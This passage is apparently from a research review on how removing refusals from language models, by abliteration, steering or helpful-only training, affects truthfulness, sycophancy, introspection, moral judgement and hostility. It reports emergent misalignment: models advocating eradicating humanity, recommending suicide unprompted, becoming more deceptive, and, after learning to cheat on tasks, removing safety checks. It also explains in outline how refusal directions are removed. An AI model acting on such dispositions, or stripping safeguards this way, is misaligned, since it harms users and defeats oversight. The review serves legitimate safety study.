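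A random direction can also be too weak a comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it usually carries only a tiny part of a model's activity, so deleting it may disturb the model less than deleting the refusal direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* corrected for this by matching the size of the two disturbances. In most settings, the random edit did not improve the model's detection of injected concepts, and in some it made detection worse. The improvement after abliteration is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of editing the model.

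### Whether a readiness to say yes explains both results

The modified models could be readier to say yes, which would make them both detect more injected concepts and claim planted words as their own more often. That would also fit with sycophancy, in the sense of a readiness to agree. The false-alarm rates rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the modified Gemma gives the same answers as the original but changes some "no" answers to "yes" at random. To reach 63.8 per cent detection, it would have to change 59 per cent of them, and its false-alarm rate would then also be about 59 per cent, but the actual rate was 7.3 per cent.

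A lower threshold for answering "yes" is a more plausible explanation. Suppose an injection raises some internal signal, the model answers "yes" when the signal passes a threshold, and the signal varies between trials along a bell curve of fixed width. The modified Gemma's rates imply that an injection raises the signal by about 1.8 standard deviations. If the original received the same signal but had a threshold high enough to detect only 10.8 per cent of injections, it would raise false alarms in about 0.1 per cent of trials without an injection, close to the 0.0 per cent the researchers reported. So the edit may have lowered the threshold without making the model more sensitive to injections. This fits the researchers' view that the original was suppressing true reports.

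Injected patterns could also make a model more likely to answer "yes" even if it does not detect them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found no such effect on unrelated questions in Claude Opus 4.1. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found shifts of less than 0.2 per cent on questions with obvious answers, up to 25.8 per cent on questions that the model often gets wrong, and up to 39.1 per cent on questions about injections. *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found little effect on factual questions but many more "yes" answers to absurd questions that resembled the one about injections. Running the same checks on an abliterated model would show whether the edit makes this problem worse.

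A general tendency to say yes explains the results on planted words much less well. It should have made models claim more of both the planted words and their own, but after the edit Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B claimed fewer of their own words, and Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B claimed fewer of both kinds. Even in Llama, claims to planted words rose by 32 points and claims to its own words by only 4, although both had plenty of room to rise. Gemma-3-27B's two results are especially hard to reconcile with a general tendency to say yes, because its detection of injections rose by 53 points while its claims to planted words rose by about 5.

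The results also do not show a general change in honesty. On an equal mix of trials with and without an injection, Gemma's answers would be right 55 per cent of the time before abliteration and 78 per cent after. On an equal mix of its own words and planted ones, the figure would fall from 57 to 51 per cent. The gain looks like greater candour about a signal the model already had. The drop may largely reflect the loss of its objections to harmful content. The two studies edited the model separately, so differences between the edits may also have contributed.

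### Claims to consciousness and feelings

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, measured how removing refusals changes what models claim about their own consciousness. They deleted the refusal direction from three small models while the models ran, and asked each to rate itself from 0 to 10. The average rating for being conscious rose from 2.31 to 4.61, and the average for being sentient (able to feel such things as pleasure and pain) rose from 2.12 to 4.61. The individual results behind these averages differ greatly.

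| Model | Conscious: original | Conscious: modified | Sentient: original | Sentient: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.34 | 6.29 | 4.95 | 6.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.88 | 7.56 | 1.03 | 7.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The smallest model accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in the consciousness rating. Removing refusals evidently does not make every model claim to be conscious. Gemma-2-9B still denied consciousness almost completely, though its rating for being an agent, with something like beliefs and desires that cause its actions, rose from 0.05 to 3.37.

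The models also attributed minds to other things more readily after the edit. Kim and colleagues asked, for example, whether a television set experiences emotions and whether a mountain has free will. Average ratings rose from 1.88 to 3.66 for technology, from 2.26 to 4.33 for things like mountains and the wind, and from 4.04 to 5.59 for animals. Ratings for humans did not change significantly. The models rated their own minds about the same as those of chatbots in general, before and after the edit. The edit seems more likely to have loosened the models' standard for what has a mind than to have revealed a suppressed fact about themselves.

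Part of the change could also be noise, because a model that chose ratings at random would average 5, and most of the averages moved towards 5. Random ratings cannot explain why Gemma-2-2B rated its consciousness at 7.56, and the edit did not lower scores on a test of general knowledge. Still, Kim and colleagues compared the edited models only with the originals and with models steered to claim consciousness. They did not delete random directions, which would show how far these ratings move after any such edit.

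A model can also claim to be conscious more often without losing its refusals. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play in Llama-3.3-70B. The model then claimed to be conscious in 96 per cent of trials when a prompt told it to focus on its own focusing, compared with 16 per cent when they strengthened the same features. It never made the claim without that prompt. Suppressing the features did not make the model produce more violent, sexual or otherwise disallowed material.

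Suppressing the same features gave better TruthfulQA answers than strengthening them did, whereas abliteration usually lowers TruthfulQA scores. So a model can claim consciousness more often while its other answers become either more or less truthful.

Šekrst argues that a model's denials of consciousness are no better evidence than its affirmations if training produced both. For a self-report to count as evidence, it must be about the model itself and must depend on the state it describes. The experiments with injected concepts can test that dependence because the researchers know when they injected one. Nobody has an equivalent check for consciousness, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* warns against reading its results as evidence of consciousness. The ratings that Kim and colleagues collected therefore show that what models say about themselves changed, but not whether the new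 answers are more honest.

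## Values and attitudes toward humans after training to comply

Compliance training might change a model's values even where abliteration does not, because harmful answers among its examples could cause emergent misalignment.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it advocated eradicating humanity and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

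The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing that the answers were interesting. It was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and a wider set of tests. They also trained a version on secure code, to separate the effect of the security flaws from that of extra training on code. The table gives scores in per cent, and higher is better on every test.

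| Test | Unmodified | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Completing sentences about harm, power and other values | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Behaving ethically when rewards favour the opposite | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| The eight selected questions | not given | 95.7 | 84.1 |
| The 48 questions chosen in advance | not given | 89.9 | 83.4 |
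| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

The insecure-code model did worse on everything except refusals, which hardly changed. A model can evidently become more deceptive and hostile while still declining almost every harmful request. On TruthfulQA, the insecure-code model scored 12 points below the unmodified model and 19.5 below the secure-code version, whose training had raised its score.

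Most of the model's answers to the eight questions were still ordinary, but 7.5 per cent counted as clearly misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent for the secure-code version. The gap was widest on questions about the model's own wishes or what it would do as ruler of the world. It was only two or three percentage points when a user complained of boredom or of being fed up with a husband.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o to accept harmful requests, which is the closest match to compliance training. Schreiber and Goldstein did not include such a model in their replication, so its scores are missing from the table. The insecure-code scores are a poor substitute because users in those training examples ask for working code and get hidden flaws, whereas users in the compliance examples get the harmful help they asked for. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the deception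 score fell furthest because supplying insecure code without saying so is itself close to deception. If they are right, examples of open compliance should do less to make a model dishonest.

### What a helpful-only model gets wrong

The helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which scored 7 per cent for misalignment, is a better substitute because it also learned to comply openly. According to Wang and colleagues, in about half of its misaligned replies the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about how to handle a problem in their life. Most of the others were lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities, which users had not asked for either.

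OpenAI had trained this model to provide cruel insults and instructions for self-harm when asked, and it sometimes provided similar content without being asked. Wang and colleagues think the helpful-only training caused this, which would mean the training changed the model's disposition and not just removed its refusals. The change is narrow but dangerous for a user in distress.

The model showed no general hostility in its answers to the 44 test prompts from Betley and colleagues, although several gave it the chance. Three asked for its opinions of humans, including what is worst about them and how to fix it. Five were about power, and seven asked about its opinions or preferences. A model that had come to despise humans would probably have shown it in at least one of those 15 answers. However, the scoring counted only malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal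 or unethical acts. Merely wanting more power did not count, so the test could have missed a milder change in the model's ambitions.

The result is also better evidence about hostility than about honesty. Domingues and colleagues compared 104 trained models' scores on the eight selected questions with their results on separate tests of particular behaviours. Scores on the eight questions accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in anti-human sentiment but only 28 per cent of the variation in deception. Wang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini to cheat on programming tasks. These models scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but they became more likely to state answers confidently when the question required a tool they did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. A helpful-only model with a low misalignment score could likewise have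 become less honest.

### Adding bad advice to a model without refusals

Refusal training could also protect a model from becoming hostile when it later learns from bad examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

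Wang and colleagues trained a helpful-only GPT-4o and the ordinary version on the same wrong answers, and the two became about equally misaligned. If refusals had been suppressing hostility in the ordinary model, the helpful-only model should have become much more misaligned. They conclude that safety training made no meaningful difference in this experiment.

The result was different with reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers and a second model rewarded the inaccurate ones. Wang and colleagues ran this separately for insecure code and for advice on health, law and car maintenance. Both the ordinary o3-mini and a helpful-only version became misaligned, the helpful-only version substantially more so. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it writes itself. If a model already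 produces some harmful answers, there are more of them for the training to reward.

Lacking refusals may therefore leave a model more vulnerable to one kind of later training without making it hostile by itself. This evidence comes from OpenAI's models, and the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some requests, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of lacking refusals. Nobody has run the same experiment on an open-weight model and its modified copy.

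Even harmless further training can make the existing faults of a helpful-only model worse. When Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level. The bad replies were still mostly of the same few kinds, such as recommending suicide unprompted, whereas training on wrong advice made the model misaligned across the whole range of questions. The researchers do not know whether other slightly misaligned models behave this way, but anyone who trains a modified model further for an innocent purpose could run into the same problem.

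The share of bad examples also matters. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions and found mild misalignment once 25 per cent of the health answers or 75 per cent of the code answers were incorrect. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Compliance training might therefore cause no visible hostility if it mixes a few malicious answers with many ordinary ones, but the risk is higher if most of the answers are malicious.

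### When the spread is only a loss of refusals

Some researchers use "emergent misalignment" for a much weaker effect, in which a model that stops refusing one kind of request also stops refusing others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, removed refusals on one subject at a time from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared training on compliant answers with a method that only discouraged refusals, without supplying harmful answers.

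Both methods also reduced refusals on subjects they did not target. Targeting a broad group of safety questions in Mistral lowered its refusals of those questions from 94 per cent to 37 per cent with the method that discouraged refusals, and to 26 per cent with the method that used compliant answers. Its refusals on a test of religious bias fell from 96.5 per cent to 39.5 and 45 per cent respectively. Targeting cybersecurity with the first method lowered Mistral's refusals of safety questions from 94 to 64 per cent but barely changed its refusals on the bias test. Its MMLU scores fell by no more than about 2 points in any of these runs.

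These figures count refusals and do not measure values. The bias test consists of questions that invite stereotyped answers, and a model that starts answering them may answer fairly or unfairly. Mushtaq and colleagues did not score the answers for prejudice. Their results do show that this weaker effect, a loss of refusals, can spread to other subjects even when the training contains no harmful answers. They restored many of the lost refusals by adding examples of refusals on those subjects. In Mistral, this brought refusals on the bias test back to 96 per cent for the version trained on compliant answers, but only to 56.5 per cent for the other version.

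### How much the effect varies between open-weight models

Most models that people modify are open-weight and much smaller than GPT-4o, and training on insecure code barely changes many of them. Schreiber and Goldstein trained versions of 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on either secure or insecure code. They repeated the training with a different random starting point to check whether the result was stable. To measure values, they asked each model to complete 240 sentences and had a judge model score the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code had the speaker threaten the person with a gun.

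Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than the secure-code version, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three more models showed the effect in only one run. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model often used in research on refusal removal, changed by about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

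The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, but that pattern depends on the few with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became more misaligned. Part of that result is unsurprising, because a model trained to endanger patients will do badly on test questions about human safety. Only seven of the 12 models lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is less closely related to the training data.

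The misalignment from insecure code also appeared late. On average, models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before their values changed. Researchers sometimes continue compliance training after a model has learned the task, as Kabir and Tiganj did, to remove the last refusals. This extra training could also change the model's values, but Kabir and Tiganj did not measure hostility, so the possibility would need to be tested.

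*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives a more detailed picture. Its benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours separately, including anti-human sentiment, deception and sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad examples each and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. They measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

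shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gives hostile answers 20 per cent of the time before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. The table gives averages over the 13 training sets, with the models in order of size. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

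| Model | All eight behaviours | Anti-human sentiment | Deception | Refusals | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | 0.583 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.408 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.587 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.425 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
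| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | 0.334 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | 0.446 | −4.1 | −1.7 |

The average shift ranges from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to almost zero in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability and gave incoherent answers much more often, so general damage may explain part of its shift. The training method left many components of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain why that model shifted so little. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

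Anti-human sentiment increased in both Gemma-3 models even though they refused slightly more often than before. GPT-4o's attitude to humans also worsened without a loss of refusals. The deception figures look dramatic partly because the models' deception rates were already between 46 and 70 per cent before any training. If Gemma-4-31B started at 60 per cent, its shift of 0.425 would mean an increase to 77 per cent.

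The two studies' results for Llama-3.3-70B appear to conflict. The model showed no harmful effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment but had the second-largest shift on EMERGE. The choice of training examples probably explains most of the difference. Insecure code had one of the weaker effects among the 13 training sets. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions from the original experiment, although it made answers more discriminatory.

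Dishonesty can also appear in models that show little hostility. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became less honest after training on bad examples. Models trained on severely wrong medical advice had a deception rate of 34.5 per cent, against 22.2 per cent for models trained on normal medical data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, only five of the 15 affected cases showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a test for one will often miss the other.

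There are limits to how far the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that misaligned answers were more common on prompts that the model represents internally as similar to the training examples. For insecure code, the greater room that open-ended questions leave for bad behaviour did not fully explain this pattern. For three other training sets, open-ended questions also tended to be more similar to the training examples, so the two explanations are harder to separate. The narrow faults of the helpful-only GPT-4o fit this pattern, since its worst replies resembled the content it had learned to provide on request.

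EMERGE's test of anti-human sentiment counts a refusal as good behaviour. Using it to compare an original model with its modified copy would therefore require looking only at questions that both answer, which is possible because EMERGE records refusals separately.

### Moral judgement after abliteration

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is the most direct test of values in abliterated models. Three models judged 48 moral scenarios by choosing between fixed answers, before and after abliteration. The table shows their accuracy and their refusal rate on a set of harmful requests, both in per cent.

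| Model | Refusals: original | Refusals: modified | Moral accuracy: original | Moral accuracy: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0 | 47.5 | 75.0 | 60.4 |

With 48 scenarios, OLMo's gain amounts to two answers and Qwen's loss to three, and random edits produced changes of similar size. Llama's loss of seven answers is stronger evidence of an effect. When Reblitz-Richardson made random edits of the same size to Llama, its accuracy stayed close to 75 per cent. The loss also grew with the strength of the refusal-removing edit. At half strength, Llama's moral accuracy had already fallen by about 8 points, while it still refused 90 per cent of the harmful requests.

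Siu and colleagues found the same contrast between these Llama and Qwen models when they suppressed refusals by steering and tested the models on other ethical dilemmas. Llama's result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of 48 scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson explains that result by what each model's refusals depend on. Llama's refusals seem to draw on a broad range of moral information, so deleting the refusal direction also removes some of that information. OLMo's refusals depend mainly on a narrower signal that a request is harmful.

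Llama may have scored lower because it became less able to apply the same standards, not because its values got worse. After the edit, a linear probe could still identify moral content in all three models with 100 per cent accuracy. This resembles the result for truthfulness in the larger Qwen model, whose internal signal survived while its answers got worse. But the probe also scored 100 per cent before the edit, so it could have missed a small loss of moral information.

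Recognising a moral problem may have little influence on whether a model complies. Before any edit, OLMo complied with 77 per cent of the borderline requests whose moral content it recognised and 73 per cent of the others. If OLMo's refusals depended on a moral view of the request, it should have complied much less often when it recognised the problem.

### Political opinions and survey answers

No published study appears to have given an original model and its modified copy the same political questionnaire or survey of social values. The gap matters because chat training influences the opinions a model expresses. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier research in which pretrained base models and chat models gave systematically different answers to subjective questions. Undoing part of the chat training could plausibly change those answers again. OpenAI gave its helpful-only model 44 prompts,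 including one about its political beliefs, but the researchers scored that answer for malice, not for its politics.

Existing work on political topics mostly tests whether a model will answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined models that refuse to discuss events that the Chinese government censors. Deleting a direction associated with political sensitivity eliminated these refusals, while deleting control directions reduced them by at most 8.3 percentage points. Deleting the direction for ordinary safety refusals left refusals in 35 per cent of 48 responses. Abliteration aimed at refusals of harmful requests may therefore leave some political censorship in place. The experiment checked whether the models described the right event after the deletions, but did not measure their attitudes toward the government involved.

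Sokhansanj included requests for election disinformation in tests of 20 modified models. Writing false claims for any campaign that asks shows that a model complies, but not which side it would favour if a user asked for its opinion.

Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, come closer to measuring values. They asked 12 open-weight models, four of them abliterated, to revise, rewrite or continue almost 21,000 texts from social media and the news. A separate model scored each text before and after on five moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty. A model that consistently strengthened the language of loyalty and weakened that of fairness could influence readers without stating an opinion.

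The amount of change varied with the editing task and with whether the prompt mentioned morality. The study is less suited to isolating the effect of abliteration, because the other eight models included the exact originals of only two of the four abliterated models. The scores also describe the edited text, which depends on the writer's views and the model's style as well as any values the model might be said to have. For example, a model that makes all prose more emphatic would strengthen moral language on every side of a dispute.

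## Why removing one behaviour could change others

Removing refusals could change traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy because their directions inside the model overlap with the refusal direction. Alternatively, training a model to comply could change its persona, the character it enacts, and the new character would have its own level of honesty, manners and values.

The table lists the results that these explanations have to account for. The last row covers training on insecure code, which does not remove refusals but is included for comparison because it shows what narrow training on bad examples can do.

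| Route | Trait | Change | Models that did not change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | TruthfulQA score | Lower | None of 13 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Abliteration | False statements in free answers | More | Gemma-2-9B | July 2026 draft |
| Abliteration | Softening of court summaries | Less | Only one model tested | Swiss court study |
| Steering against refusal | Sycophancy and false friendship | More | Figures combine three models | Siu and colleagues |
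| Steering against refusal | Moral judgement | Worse in Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Siu and colleagues |
| Abliteration | Moral judgement | Worse in Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Abliteration | Optimism about shares | Higher | Neither of two | Fafuła |
| Abliteration | Stated confidence | Higher in Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-26B | Fafuła |
| Abliteration | Detecting injected concepts | Better | OLMo-3.1-32B changed little | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
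| Abliteration | Telling planted words from its own | Worse | Qwen3-32B, which hardly could before | *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* |
| Deleting the direction as the model runs | Claims to be conscious | More | Gemma-2-9B | Kim and colleagues |
| Compliance training | TruthfulQA score | Lower, with general damage | Neither of two | Kabir and Tiganj |
| Helpful-only training | Hostility | Narrow faults only | GPT-4o showed no general hostility | Wang and colleagues |
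| Training on insecure code | Hostility | More | Seven of 12 open-weight models | Schreiber and Goldstein |

Every model scored lower on TruthfulQA, and both of Fafuła's models became more optimistic. Most other traits changed in only some models.

### How overlapping directions could cause spillover

At any point in its processing, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, x. A direction is another list of the same length, scaled so that it has a length of 1. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives r·x, which measures how much of the refusal direction r is present in the activity. Abliteration takes that part away:

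x′ = x − (r·x)r

Now suppose that t is a direction for some other trait, such as truthfulness. The reading along t was t·x before the edit. Afterwards it is

t·x′ = t·x − (t·r)(r·x)

so the edit has shifted the reading by −(t·r)(r·x). The term t·r is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If t·r = 0.3 and r·x = 2, the reading falls by 0.6. If the directions are perpendicular, t·r = 0 and the reading stays the same, however strong the refusal signal was.

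The sign of the shift depends on the signs of both r·x and the overlap. If r·x is −2 for some prompt, the same overlap of 0.3 raises the reading by 0.6. Abliteration sets r·x to zero on every prompt, including harmless ones, where it may not usually be zero. The edit can therefore change the answer to a request that no model would refuse, such as one for a share forecast.

Overlap could also explain how a model keeps its knowledge but answers less truthfully, as the larger Qwen model did in the July 2026 experiment. Suppose a true statement scores 1.5 along the truth direction and a false one scores −0.5. If the edit lowers both by 0.6, they score 0.9 and −1.1. A probe that divides them at zero still classifies both correctly, but the later layers now receive a slightly lower truth score for every statement, which could be enough to change the model's answer when two options are close. *The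 Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives another reason to expect knowledge to survive. It identifies several truth directions perpendicular to one another, the first of which classifies statements with 85 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the subject. An edit that disturbed one direction would not necessarily disturb the others.

The formula describes a single layer and leaves out how later layers transform the result. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction can change the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular, so a cosine of zero does not guarantee that a trait will be unaffected. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence, under which intervening on either direction must not affect the other anywhere in the model. Ong and colleagues also found that a large cosine does not reliably predict a side effect.

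### Refusal has more than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal, whereas the formula treats refusal as a single direction. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions in positive amounts, and removing any direction in it makes the model answer harmful requests. They also found refusal directions that pass their test of independence, which suggests that a model has several separate mechanisms for refusing.

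Directions that suppress refusals equally well can overlap with truthfulness to different degrees. With r·x = 2, removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with truthfulness lowers the truthfulness reading by 0.6, while removing one with a cosine of 0.05 lowers it by 0.1. This would explain why removing an optimised direction lowered the models' TruthfulQA scores less than removing the standard one. It may also explain why two studies disagreed about whether Llama or Qwen did worse on ToxiGen. For many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, most of the candidate directions that Wollschläger and colleagues calculated in the standard way were unusable because their side effects were too large.

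Joad and colleagues calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests that lack necessary information and of requests that treat the model as a human being. In Gemma-2-9B, most cosines between these directions were from 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled refusals based on a lack of information or ability.

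Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The directions differed in how they made it refuse. Some made it cite a policy, while others made it ask for more context or deflect the question. When Joad and colleagues broke the directions into smaller components, they found a core that the categories share and many specialised components for particular styles and subjects. An edit to the shared core could plausibly change how a model pushes back in general, including when it corrects a user or says that it is only an AI.

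### What researchers have measured of the overlap

The most useful measurement would be the cosine between the refusal direction and a truth or sycophancy direction, in a model that is also tested after abliteration. Published values for either cosine are hard to find, but several related measurements exist.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for seven traits in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was harmlessness, which can stand in imperfectly for refusal. They derived its direction by telling the model either that it was a safe assistant or that it had no safety constraints, whereas the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

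The seven directions were far from perpendicular, with cosines averaging 0.24 to 0.42 in absolute value. Harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness and willingness to accept correction tended to point one way, and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence the opposite way. The average cosine between the two groups ranged from −0.20 in Qwen to −0.45 in Gemma. If the refusal direction behaves like the harmlessness direction, deleting it when r·x is positive should lower the honesty reading and raise the sycophancy reading. Arditi and colleagues and Siu and colleagues found behavioural changes with the same signs.

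A cosine of this size is not always remarkable, because directions calculated from real prompts share a good deal of structure to begin with. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen2.5-7B's, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports cosines of 0.44 to 0.73 between directions for sycophancy and lying in six models. When the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the data, 5 per cent of the reshuffles gave cosines above a threshold that ranged from 0.30 to 0.50, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's cosine of 0.44 only just exceeded its threshold of 0.38. Sycophancy and lying therefore overlap, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

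*Who's asking?* (2024) reports cosine similarities of 0.88 between the directions for refusal and a selfish persona, and 0.76 between those for refusal and a power-seeking persona. Some of this similarity may come from the format of the answers, because directions whose examples ended in "yes" resembled each other regardless of topic.

### Whether a shifted reading changes behaviour

A shift along a trait direction changes the trait only if the model uses that direction to produce it. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) tested this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B and found very different results for the two traits.

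For refusal, they disabled the internal connections that contributed most to the refusal signal, which made the model far less inclined to refuse 64 harmful requests. They then restored a single number, the model's reading along the refusal direction, while leaving the connections disabled. This recovered 94.2 per cent of the lost inclination to refuse.

Researchers asked a model the same question twice, first telling it to be sycophantic and then telling it not to be. Copying the sycophancy reading from the second run into the first closed less than a third of the gap in behaviour between them. Pushing the model away from sycophancy while it read the prompt closed 54.5 per cent of the gap, pushing it along a different direction while it wrote closed 21.0 per cent, and doing both closed 74.9 per cent. Sycophancy seems to depend on more of the model's activity than any one direction captures.

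*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that adding sycophancy directions to a neutral model reproduced most of the sycophantic behaviour, but removing the same directions from a sycophantic model changed its behaviour by less than 7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model stores sycophancy redundantly.

These results are hard to reconcile with the overlap explanation. If deleting a sycophancy direction barely affects sycophancy, deleting a refusal direction that only partly overlaps with it should do even less. But social behaviours changed more than anything else when Siu and colleagues suppressed refusals. The increase in sycophancy may instead come from losing a shared tendency to push back, which the refusal direction could encode without resembling a sycophancy direction.

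### Personas inside a model

According to the persona explanation, a language model learns to represent many kinds of writer because it needs to do so to predict their text well. Chat training then makes one character, a helpful assistant, the default. If further training contains reckless advice, one easy way to make such answers more probable is to strengthen a reckless character that the model already represents. This also strengthens the character's other traits, including on subjects that the training never mentioned.

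Researchers look for these characters in two main ways. In the first, they choose a trait beforehand and compute a persona vector, which is the model's average activity when it enacts the trait minus its average activity when it enacts the opposite. In the second, they look for persona features by training another program, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activity into a very large number of components, only a few of which are active at a time. They then work out from examples what each component responds to.

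Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. The component that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. When only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, the feature's activity had already risen, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of a helpful-only o3-mini after it was rewarded for insecure code.

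However, the bad behaviour came from several features rather than a single evil character. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Different sets of bad advice activated different mixtures of features and produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. The persona explanation therefore predicts that groups of traits will change together, but not that every trait will get worse.

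Training on bad advice also weakens the model's default assistant character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examined the features that became less active after this training. The feature whose activity fell most is especially active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned version, without making the answers incoherent. But for many of the features that restored good behaviour, weakening them in the original model caused only limited misalignment. A model that loses some of its assistant character may therefore lose a protection without becoming hostile.

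### How personas affect refusals

Zhong and Li (2026) showed in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that personas and refusals interact in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a persona vector for compliance cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent, although more than half of the new responses were degenerate text rather than real compliance. Then removing the persona direction in a late layer restored refusals to 96.8 per cent, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. The same pattern appeared in Qwen but was weaker.

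The cosine between the compliant persona and the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona did not simply cancel that direction. Adding the refusal direction back in an early layer did not restore refusals, but adding it in late layers partly did. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still detects when it should refuse, and that the persona then determines whether it does.

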